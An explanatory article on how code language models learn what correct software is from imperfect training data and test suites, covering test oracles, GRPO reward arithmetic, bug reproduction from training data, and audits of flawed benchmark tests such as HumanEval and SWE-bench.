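# How language models learn what correct software is when the training signal is unreliable

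## What makes a program correct, and how a model is taught it

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Source code is text, so they can also write programs. In 2021 they could complete short functions, and by 2026 they could work through whole software projects, editing files and running commands. They learn to do this from two training signals, existing code and automatic checks. People wrote the existing code for their own purposes, and it contains mistakes. The checks are usually sets of tests run on the model's output during training, and they accept some incorrect programs and reject some correct ones. How these errors affect a model depends on what "correct" means for a program and on how training uses test results to change the model.

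### Correct with respect to what

A program is correct when it agrees with its specification: a statement, formal or in plain language, of what the program must do. For a function, this means that every input the specification covers leads to an output the specification allows, and that the function finishes at all. Correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, so the same code can be correct under one specification and wrong under another. Take a short Python function:

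```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a function takes a year and returns true when the year is divisible by 4. The function is correct if the task was "return true for multiples of 4", but wrong if the task was "return true for leap years", because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The year 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not, so the function gives the wrong answer for 1900.

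Programmers check such a function with a test suite, a finite set of inputs and checks, rather than against every year, and they treat passing all the checks as success. Suppose the suite for the leap-year task tests only that 2023 gives false and 2024 gives true. The function passes both tests but is still wrong for 1900. A wrong program that the verifier accepts is called a false positive. "Verifier" here means whatever decides during training whether an output is correct, such as a test suite, a program analyser, a proof checker or another model.

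More tests help, but how much depends on who picks them. A tester who thinks of the century rule can catch the bug with one test. The function is wrong for only three years in every 400, so a suite of 100 randomly chosen years would miss the bug almost half the time (0.9925 to the power of 100 is about 0.47).

In *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra explained why running more tests does not establish that a program is correct. He considered checking the multiplication instruction on his university's 27-bit machine by trying every pair of numbers. There are 2^54 pairs, so at 2^14 multiplications a second the check would take 2^40 seconds, which Dijkstra rounded to 30,000 years. Any test suite that people can actually run covers a tiny fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their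 absence. This is slightly too strong, because trying every input does prove a function correct if the set of inputs is finite, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. For example, a function that only needs to handle the years 1 to 10,000 can be tested on all of them. Exhaustive testing is not possible for a function that takes a text of any length, or for a change to a whole project.

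The remedy in *On the reliability of programs* was to reason about a program's structure instead of treating it as a sealed box. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, rules out a perfect automatic judge of arbitrary code. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. A particular program can still be proved correct (the leap-year function with the century rule added is an easy case), and some training setups reward a model for proofs that a proof checker accepts.

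### Where the right answers come from

Running a program on a test input is easy, but someone also has to know what the program should have returned. Software engineers call a procedure that tells right behaviour from wrong a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. For example, to write a correct leap-year test for 1900, a tester must know that 1900 was not a leap year. A tester who believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year will write a test that requires true, which a correct function will fail and a function with the same mistake will pass.

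Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the research in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* and found that researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of test inputs, but had put much less effort into automating the expected outputs. Sometimes a formal specification or an earlier version of the program supplies the expected output. A crash is an obvious fault even without a specification. When none of this is enough, a person who knows informally what the program is for has to judge whether the output is correct.

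The survey also defines the two ways an oracle can go wrong, by comparing it with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always answers correctly. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right according to the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general no oracle is both. These definitions apply to single runs of a program, but a test suite is used to judge the whole program, so it can accept a wrong program even if its oracle is right on every run. In the leap-year suite, both expected answers are right, and the false positive comes entirely from a year the suite doesn't test.

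The opposite error is a false negative, in which the verifier rejects a correct program. Suppose a programmer writes the function with the full century rule, and the suite contains a third test that passes in the text "abc" instead of a number and requires an error with the message "invalid year". The task never mentioned a message, so the function raises Python's ordinary error and fails the test. Adding more inputs doesn't fix this, because the test requires more than the specification does. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in programming tasks collected for training, where some descriptions left so much open that a unit test could penalise a valid solution.

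The test's author may have wanted the message from the start, in which case the fault lies in the task description. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, takes roughly this view. It argues that tests stand in for human intent, and that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Even then, a model that sees only the description can only guess at what is missing, and it cannot distinguish the penalty for missing an unstated requirement from the penalty for a bug.

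### The benchmarks

Much of the research on code models uses three collections of tasks, and they differ in who supplied the right answers.

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, each with a function signature, a short description and an average of 7.7 tests. They wrote new problems because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains solutions to many existing ones. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* introduced MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, each with a brief description in plain language and a few input-output checks. SWE-bench gives the model the code repository of a real project and a report of a bug or missing feature, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

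In SWE-bench-style tasks the tests come from the project's own history. When a developer resolves an issue, the change that the project merges often contains both the repair and new tests for it. *The Verification Horizon* describes how to turn such a change into a task automatically:

1. Split the merged change into a fix patch and a test patch.
2. Restore the repository to its state before the fix.
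3. Confirm that the new tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place.

The new tests then serve as hidden tests, which the model does not see and which decide the score or the reward. The merged fix serves as the reference solution, a program accepted as correct. Task builders often add older tests of behaviour that should not change. They call these "pass-to-pass" tests, and the new ones "fail-to-pass".

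This procedure addresses the oracle problem with little extra work, because a developer who understood the issue has already written the fix and the tests. Its weakness is that step 3 checks the tests against only one solution. If the developer's fix gives the error "invalid year" and the developer's test looks for those words, the task passes validation but then rejects every correct fix that words the error differently. *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that the procedure establishes that the tests run and can tell the old code from the new, but not whether they match the task description. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such verifiers, found that they reject some correct solutions and accept some incorrect ones.

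Still, tests were a large improvement. Researchers used to score generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences from machine translation. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for their model's HumanEval answers and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, with incorrect programs often scoring higher than correct ones. In the leap-year task, for example, the faulty function shares most of its text with a correct one, while a correct version that calls Python's calendar library shares almost none.

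The usual score on these benchmarks is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each. If a model writes eight programs for a task and three pass the tests, its estimated pass@1 on that task is 3/8. A false positive, meaning an incorrect program that passes the tests, raises this score as much as a correct program does.

### Three stages of training

Developers first train the model to predict existing code, adjusting it to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so it doesn't measure what the code does when it runs. If half the leap-year functions in the data check only whether the year is divisible by 4, a model that fits the data well will make the same mistake about half the time.

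Codex shows how little this stage checks for correctness. To train it, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories and filtered them down to 159 GB. The filters removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters or digits, but they didn't run any of the code. Even so, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3, a general model of the time, solved none. Imitating unchecked code evidently teaches a model a good deal about code that works, presumably because most public code more or less works.

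The second stage is fine-tuning on chosen examples. The loss stays the same, so the model learns correctness through the choice of examples. Chen and colleagues assembled about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-practice sites, and about 40,000 more from open-source projects. To get around the oracle problem for the projects, they logged the inputs and outputs of every function called while a project's own tests ran, and turned those logs into unit tests. The expected output was therefore whatever the function had returned, even if a bug had made it wrong.

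They then had Codex write 100 solutions to each problem and threw out the problems for which none passed, reasoning that these were either ambiguous or too hard. This removes problems whose tests reject everything, but not those whose tests accept incorrect solutions. The further-trained model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval. Newer recipes also fine-tune on recordings of whole sessions in which another model searched a repository, edited files and ran commands. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, lists one such collection.

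In both of these stages the model learns from programs that somebody else supplied. In the third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it learns from programs it writes itself. The model samples answers, a verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which applied the method to mathematics and to instructions that a short program can check, such as a length limit. An answer earned a reward of 10 if the verifier found it correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

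For code, the verifier is normally a test suite. *Rufus-Air* uses a typical setup. Once the model has finished working on a repository, the system copies the tests into the sandbox (an isolated machine where the code can do no harm), runs them, and returns 1 if all pass and 0 if any fails. Each score requires a full session, which can take hundreds of commands, so the coding run used only about 4,000 tasks.

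### From test results to updates

Training needs a method for turning a reward of 1 or 0 into a change to the model. The most common is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and uses the estimate to tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares the rewards of a group of answers sampled for the same task. In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came from a learned reward model, but the arithmetic is the same when they come from tests.

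For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives this same number. The update then pushes up the probability of each token in answers with a positive advantage and pushes down the others, within limits on how far a single step can go.

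Suppose the model writes eight leap-year functions and three of them pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each passing function gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77. This calculation divides by the group size to compute the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The convention varies, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and dividing by one less than the group size gives +1.21 and −0.72 instead. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.625 and −0.375.

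Now suppose the suite is the three tests from before: 2023, 2024 and the unmentioned error message. Three of the eight functions pass, and each gets an advantage of +1.29, though only two have the century rule and the third just checks divisibility by 4. One of the five that fail has a correct century rule but no custom message. All of its tokens get −0.77, including those that implement the century rule, because the advantage applies equally to every token in a function. If the other four are simply broken, an errorless verifier would also have passed three of the eight functions, giving the same mean and the same two advantages. The training statistics therefore don't show that a wrong program was rewarded and a correct one penalized.

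A passing answer's advantage, which sets how strongly GRPO reinforces it, also depends on how the rest of the group did. When a share p of the answers passes, each passing answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). That is 1.29 when three of eight answers pass and 2.65 when only one does. GRPO therefore reinforces a false positive most on tasks where the model otherwise fails, which are also the tasks where the group is least likely to contain a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

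The model learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal. If all eight functions pass, or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *DAPO* (2025), a training system built on GRPO, therefore discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results. Wrong programs can also produce equal rewards. If the suite tests only 2023 and 2024, and all eight functions check only whether the year is divisible by 4, they all pass. Training then neither reinforces nor corrects the mistake, and the task counts as solved.

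Some systems give partial credit, which makes ties rarer. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The reward was the fraction of target checks that passed, or zero if the model's change broke any pass-to-pass test. The trained model improved significantly on task sets released after the training data was collected, so this kind of reward can teach skills that carry over to new tasks.

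Partial credit does change which programs are rewarded, though. If a test for 1900 is added to the first two, the function that only checks divisibility by 4 passes two of the three tests. The suite now detects the bug, but the function still receives a reward of 0.67. Under GRPO, if the other seven samples in its group receive zero, its advantage is +2.65. A fully correct function in its place would have the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference between 0.67 and 1. The faulty function gets a lower advantage than another sample only if that sample passes all three tests.

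## What models learn from code that contains bugs

Pre-training teaches a model to predict existing code, including its bugs. A bug in the training data may or may not appear in the output, depending largely on whether other authors made the same mistake and on how the system turns the model's probabilities into text.

### Imitating many authors at once

A model that fits its training data well repeats mistakes about as often as they appear in the data, so training alone doesn't average out errors. If 70% of the leap-year functions in the data include the century rule, sampling from the model's probabilities produces a correct function about 70% of the time.

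Most systems sharpen the probabilities before sampling by raising each one to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the correct version's share rises from 70% to 84%. As T approaches zero, the system always picks the most probable option. This works like a vote among the programmers whose code is in the training data, and it removes mistakes that only a minority of them make.

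A vote can be much more reliable than the voters. If 11 authors are each right with probability 0.7 and err independently, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{11-k}\approx 0.92$$

With 101 such authors, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. But this gain depends on the authors making their mistakes independently. If all 11 learned from the same tutorial and are right on the same 70% of tasks, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and adding more authors who learned from that tutorial doesn't help. When most authors share a mistake, sharpening the distribution by lowering the temperature makes correct code less likely. If only 4 of the 11 include the century rule, plain sampling (T = 1) writes the correct function 36% of the time. At T = 0.5 that falls to 25%, and near zero the system almost never writes it.

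Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the term "transcendence" for the favourable case, in which a model becomes better than every expert it imitates. They proved that low-temperature sampling can produce this result and demonstrated it with chess. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at a rating of about 1500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its sources in this way, and the researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data.

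### When the code above is buggy

A model predicts what follows the code it is given, so the code already in a file changes how much weight the model gives to different kinds of authors. Suppose half the authors are careful and omit the century rule from leap-year functions 10% of the time, while the other half are careless and omit it 60% of the time. Overall, 35% of functions lack the rule. Now suppose the file so far is full of unchecked inputs, a pattern nine times as common among careless authors. The probability that a careless author wrote the file is then 0.9, and the probability of the bug is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55. Low-temperature sampling favors the more likely version, so it usually produces the bug here, though it would usually avoid it in a neutral file.

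In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones, even when the prompt asked for correct code, and that the gap grew with model size. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh et al., 2023) tested models on partly written HumanEval solutions with changed operators. A single changed operator cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, an open model, by more than half. These were completion models, which could only add text after the bug. A current coding agent can go back and edit the faulty line, so the drop would probably not be the same size.

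Developers can also use context deliberately, by marking training data for quality. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) tested a method that puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each piece of training text, according to an automatic score, and supplies the "good" marker when generating. One task scored Python code for compliance with the language's style guide. Of the five training objectives compared, this one gave the best trade-off between satisfying the score and keeping general ability. The model still sees the bad examples, but learns to associate them with a marker that isn't supplied during generation. However, the method needs a way to score the data, and style violations are much easier for a program to count than bugs.

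### Scattered and shared errors

An experiment with deliberately corrupted labels shows how much it matters whether mistakes are independent or shared. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves. They started with 45,000 correctly labelled training programs and corrupted some of the labels, replacing each either with a random other label or with the next label in the list. The second method gave all the mislabelled programs for a given problem the same wrong label.

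CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code, reached 98.05% accuracy with clean labels. Randomly changing half the labels lowered its accuracy by only 2 points, while shifting 40% of the labels to the next label lowered it by 12.5 points. Two other pre-trained models lost less than 2 points with the random changes and 8 to 10 points with the shifted labels.

The share of labels each answer receives explains the gap. When half the labels are random, the right answer still has 50% of them and each of the 249 wrong answers has about 0.2%. When 40% of the labels are shifted, they all go to a single wrong answer, so the right answer leads it by only 60% to 40%. Wang and colleagues kept the shifted share below half because above that a model would learn the wrong label as the true one.

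Pre-training also mattered. An LSTM, an older kind of network, was trained from scratch and lost more than 36 points in both cases. Its accuracy on held-out programs peaked after about 15 passes through the data, then fell as it kept fitting the wrong labels. CodeBERT's accuracy peaked within a few passes and stayed there. The experiment supports the general pattern, but its percentages are a poor guide to code generation. The pre-trained models had only about 125 million parameters and chose one label per program, whereas writing a program takes hundreds of choices, any of which can be wrong.

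### Buggy lines and their fixes

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models tend to reproduce the particular bugs they saw in training. The study used 16,899 pairs from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects. Each pair has a faulty line, for example one with a wrong operator or number, and the line that later replaced it.

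The study could only use models with known training data. Of the 50 best models on one coding leaderboard, only two had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2. The study tested StarCoder2 at three sizes (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters) and two other small models, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. All five were trained at least partly on Stack-v2, a 68-terabyte collection of public code.

To check which lines were in Stack-v2, the researchers used a data portrait, a compact index of the collection. The index ignores spaces, divides each file into consecutive 50-character stretches, and stores a fingerprint of each one. Any passage of at least 99 characters copied from the collection must therefore contain one complete stored stretch. Most of the lines were shorter than that, so the researchers padded them on both sides with the surrounding code. The index wrongly reports a match about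 0.1% of the time. The padding can also cause errors, because a match always includes the middle of the line but can miss one end, where the bug may be.

This gave four groups. The last two columns of the table show how often StarCoder2-7B's probabilities favoured the fix, by two different measures.

| In the training data | Pairs | Average commits until the fix | Fix favoured, by least likely token | Fix favoured, by geometric mean |
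|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 (67%) | 4,735 | 76% | 57% |
| Both versions | 2,169 (13%) | 9,328 | 73% | 51% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 (14%) | 6,373 | 68% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 (7%) | 14,152 | 78% | 44% |

For both measures, the researchers gave the model the code above the line and recorded the probability of each token in the buggy and the fixed version. One measure compares the least likely token in each version. The fix scored higher on this measure in 68% to 79% of pairs, in every group and for all three models in the published results. The other measure compares the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its results depended on which versions the model had seen. When StarCoder2-7B had seen only one version, it favoured that version.

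SmolLM3 switched in the same way. The paper describes Mellum-4B as an exception on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, but this is probably an error in the table. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two measures must rank every pair identically, and Mellum's geometric mean does switch, from 64% for the fix to 47%.

The researchers then had the models write the line themselves, five times per pair at a temperature of 0.8, and looked for exact matches. In all four groups, the models reproduced the bug considerably more often than the fix, the reverse of the result for the least likely token. They did so most when only the bug had been in the training data. Having seen only the fix helped StarCoder2 slightly and SmolLM3 hardly at all. The three sizes of StarCoder2 performed similarly, so a larger model did not help within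 this range.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the models have in some sense learned that the fix is more probable, but that sampling still yields the bug. A simpler explanation is that how often a model samples a line depends on the product of all its token probabilities, not on the lowest one. Suppose the buggy line has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the fix has four tokens at 0.5 each. The fix's least likely token is more probable than the bug's, 0.5 against 0.3. But the product is 0.243 for the bug and 0.0625 for the fix, so at temperature 1 the model writes the bug almost four times as often. Fixes in this dataset also tend to be longer than the bugs they replace, and each extra token lowers the product.

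By the least-likely-token measure, all three models favoured the fix less when they had seen only the fix than when they had seen only the bug. This is another reason not to treat the measure as evidence that a model knows which code is correct. The measure may still be useful for choosing among several candidate lines, as the paper proposes.

Exposure to bugs can't be the whole reason models reproduce them, since the models preferred the buggy version even when neither version was in the training data. Each bug in the collection is something a programmer wrote at that point in the file, and it often passed review and tests, so it is a natural line to write there. The code above it may also not show which version is right. Comparing the groups is more informative, but the pairs weren't randomly assigned to them. Bugs seen without their fixes had survived more than 14,000 commits on average,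 over twice the figure for the whole dataset, and models may produce bugs that people overlook for so long even without having seen them.

The models' preferences also depended on the kind of bug. For wrong operators, they favoured the fix regardless of what they had seen. For wrong numbers, they tended to favour the version they had seen. By geometric mean, Mellum-4B favoured the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31 when it had seen only the fix, but the fix in 56 and the bug in 102 when it had seen only the bug. This makes sense because the surrounding code often implies the right operator, while a constant such as a timeout or a buffer size may have to be memorised.

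### Copying or coincidence

The best-known claim that models copy old bugs comes from Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of faults in Java projects, and had seven models continue the code from just before each faulty line. They compared the first generated line with the buggy and fixed versions by textual similarity, without running the code, and classified it as identical to one of them, close to one of them, or unlike both.

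GPT-4o exactly reproduced the fixed line in 151 cases and the buggy line in 152. On average, the seven models matched or resembled the fix about as often as the bug, 151 times to 149. The models did better on ordinary lines of similar structure from the same projects. GPT-4, for instance, exactly matched 30% of those lines, compared with 12% of the fixed lines.

Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and they treat these exact matches as memorised. Pooling the counts in their results gives about 40%. More importantly, they had no access to the training data of models such as GPT-4o, so they infer memorisation from the match alone. Short lines have few plausible endings, so a model can make the same mistake as the original programmer without having seen it.

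A test on newer code gives some support to the memorisation account. In ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023, only 21% of GPT-4o's buggy completions were exact copies, compared with 83% in Defects4J. Models are much more likely to have trained on Defects4J, whose projects are old and widely copied. But ConDefects comes from programming contests, so its code differs in kind as well as age. Although GPT-4o copied fewer bugs exactly, the balance between completions near the fix and completions near the bug barely changed, at 29% and 30%.

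The researchers also tested a vote among the seven models. For each bug, they took one completion from each model and kept the one most similar to the rest. Of the chosen completions that resembled either the buggy or the fixed line, 51% matched or were closer to the fix, about the same as for individual models. If the models had made independent mistakes and been right more often than not, the vote should have helped. The result is consistent with the models sharing mistakes, which is plausible for models that learned from much the same public code. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, did little better, with 192 completions that matched or resembled the fix and 178 that matched or resembled the bug.

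### Removing flawed examples

Comparisons of this kind don't show whether bad training examples cause bad output. Testing this requires training the same model with and without them. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quality In, Quality Out*, using 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, the predecessor of Stack-v2. They ran Semgrep, which searches code for known bad patterns, on every function. It flagged 4.98% of them, and another 0.84% were not valid Python. They then fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on all the functions and another on the 4.16 million left after removing the flagged and invalid ones. Both copies wrote functions for the same 551,641 descriptions.

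| | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Generated functions flagged by Semgrep | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Generated functions with invalid syntax | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 51% | 50% |

Essentially only the fine-tuning data differed between the two models, which is good evidence that the change in data caused the drop from 5.85% to 2.16%. In one example, the first model hashed an identifier with MD5, an outdated algorithm that Semgrep flags, and the second used SHA-256. The second model's fine-tuning set contained no flagged examples, so the remaining 2.16% must have other sources. Some of it probably comes from the pre-training data, which the researchers could not clean.

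What the experiment established is narrower than the title suggests. Semgrep both chose the examples to remove and graded the output, so the second model had learned to avoid the patterns that Semgrep looks for. A manual check of 400 warnings found that 97.75% were justified, which makes false alarms a minor concern but says nothing about the faults Semgrep misses. Of its 686 rules, 582 concern security and only 37 correctness. (Whether a model can learn security from examples is a separate question, taken up later.)

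The unchanged HumanEval score needs the same caution. Improta and colleagues present it as good news because cleaning the data did not reduce functional correctness. But correctness warnings affected only about 6% of the flagged functions, or roughly 0.3% of the training set. The filter left in place almost all the functions that return wrong answers, so there was little reason for the score to rise. A one-point difference on HumanEval also amounts to only one or two of its 164 problems.

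The breakdown by type supports the same conclusion. The published shares imply that the number of maintainability warnings in the output fell by about 71%, but correctness warnings fell by only about a third. Syntax errors hardly changed. They were more than eight times as common in the first model's output as in its training data, so the model can't have copied most of them.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) reviewed 114 papers on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in generated code, and found 14 that link incorrect or outdated training code to incorrect output. In the best controlled of these, removing code that doesn't compile made the model's programs correct more often, with the architecture, the amount of training and all the other data held fixed. Most of the evidence is weaker, because few studies change one property of the data while holding everything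 else constant. Many only observe a fault in a model's output and propose the training data as the explanation. One project that changed its data in several ways at once improved every model it tested, but two of the changes tested separately had no statistically significant overall effect.

The strongest causal evidence is about flaws that a program can detect, such as code that doesn't compile or matches a known bad pattern. Removing this code from the training data makes models produce less of it, and sometimes makes their output more correct. No comparable experiment has been done at scale for ordinary logic errors, such as a leap-year function that omits the century rule, because nobody has a practical way to find them all in millions of functions.

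### Correcting the examples

Deleting a training example that has a bad answer also removes the task, so an alternative is to keep the task and replace the answer. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied this approach when both the example answers and the judgements about them are unreliable.

The researchers needed tasks with known right answers, so that they could measure progress, and supervisors that often got those answers wrong. They used small language models as the supervisors. In the coding experiment, they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on correct database queries and had it write queries for new questions. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on these flawed answers. They also trained a second version of the small model to compare two answers and pick the better one.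 The mathematics and instruction-following experiments worked the same way, with various pairs of model sizes.

In every case the large model outperformed the small model whose answers it had imitated, but fell well short of the same large model trained on correct answers. This fits the pattern of scattered and shared errors. The small model's one-off mistakes had no pattern for the large model to learn, but it could learn the mistakes that the small model made consistently. Ye and colleagues stress that errors in such data tend to be systematic because they come from failures of reasoning.

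The researchers then trained on comparisons, the usual next step, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO shows the model pairs of its own answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, while a penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. When the small model supplied the comparisons, several rounds of DPO improved the model being trained little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

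With perfect comparisons, a weak penalty worked best because it let the model change a lot. With unreliable comparisons, a weak penalty let the model learn the judge's mistakes, and performance fell. A strong penalty prevented that but kept the model close to its starting point, which already included errors learned from the examples, so no setting solved both problems.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the training set:

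1. Split the examples into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it did not train on.
3. Have the unreliable judge compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the revised examples, and repeat.

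The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes it memorised from its training questions when it is asked those questions again. Training starts from a fresh copy so that the new model doesn't keep what the previous one learned from answers that have since been replaced.

A judge that is often wrong can still improve a dataset. Suppose the judge compares each old answer in the dataset with a new one and keeps the one it prefers. Only the new answer is correct in a share *a* of the comparisons, only the old one is correct in a share *b*, and in these cases the judge picks the correct answer with probability *q*. The share of correct examples then changes by *aq* − *b*(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). The judge therefore has to be right more than half the time if *a* equals *b*, but only more than a third of the time if *a* is twice *b*.

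By the same arithmetic, replacing answers without any judge should also work when the new ones are better on average. It didn't. When the researchers swapped in new answers blindly, performance declined. They suspect model collapse, the gradual degradation that can occur when models train on unfiltered output from earlier models. Even an unreliable judge was worth having. (How well a model can judge code that it wrote itself is a matter for a later section.)

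With the small model as the judge, refinement beat DPO in all four experiments, including the one on database queries, where the researchers scored answers by running the queries. They then repeated the test with people, using general instructions and no code. Participants had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute to make each comparison. Refinement again did better over two rounds, while DPO improved quickly with a weak penalty and then levelled off. One participant had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a kind of woodland, and another accepted the model's correct explanation instead.

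## How often tests misjudge programs

Since 2023, researchers have audited the test suites of the main benchmarks and several public training datasets for wrong programs that pass and correct ones that fail. Reported error rates range from under 1% to more than 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each audit counted, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

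### Too few inputs and wrong references

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average number of HumanEval tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. Their tool, EvalPlus, gave ChatGPT the reference solution and prompted it for about 30 inputs likely to expose bugs. EvalPlus then produced up to 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers also specified which inputs are valid, so that a program wouldn't fail on an input the task doesn't cover.

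Almost all of the 26 models tested scored lower on the new tests. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that about one in seven of its answers that passed the original tests was wrong. In one problem, ChatGPT had to return the elements common to two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted them to a set, which doesn't keep the order, but the original inputs happened not to reveal the mistake. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones.

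The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also built a suite of about 16 tests per problem, chosen partly because they caught wrong programs written by other models. This suite lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as far as the full set did. With about 11 tests per problem, chosen only to run the same branches of the reference solution as the full set, GPT-4 scored 86.0%. Running a faulty line of code reveals the bug only if the input makes the result wrong and the test checks that result.

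EvalPlus generates tests from the reference solutions, so any mistake in a solution would carry over to its tests. The researchers therefore rewrote all the solutions and compared the results with the originals. They found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten solutions had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were very slow. The solution for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake.

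### Tests written for one fix

In repository tasks, the developer who wrote the tests usually already had the fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, points out that such tests can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than to define a standard that any solution could meet. The issue, the code and the tests also often come out of long discussions between contributors, so the issue text may leave out things they all knew.

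OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two examples. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Both examples survived that review:

- An issue in pylint, a code-checking tool, asks for type hints to appear in its diagrams. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The issue never mentions the name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests even start.
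- A change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues with one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

Tests written for one fix can also be too lenient, because the developer had no reason to anticipate mistakes that other people or models would make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. The task is to change how Django passes a password to a PostgreSQL database client, using a setting that accepts only text. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, but the test only tries a password that is already text. Twenty-five patches written by coding agents left out the conversion and passed, though they would fail on a numeric password. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether this is a bug that the tests missed or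 a requirement that nobody stated depends on what one thinks the issue implies.

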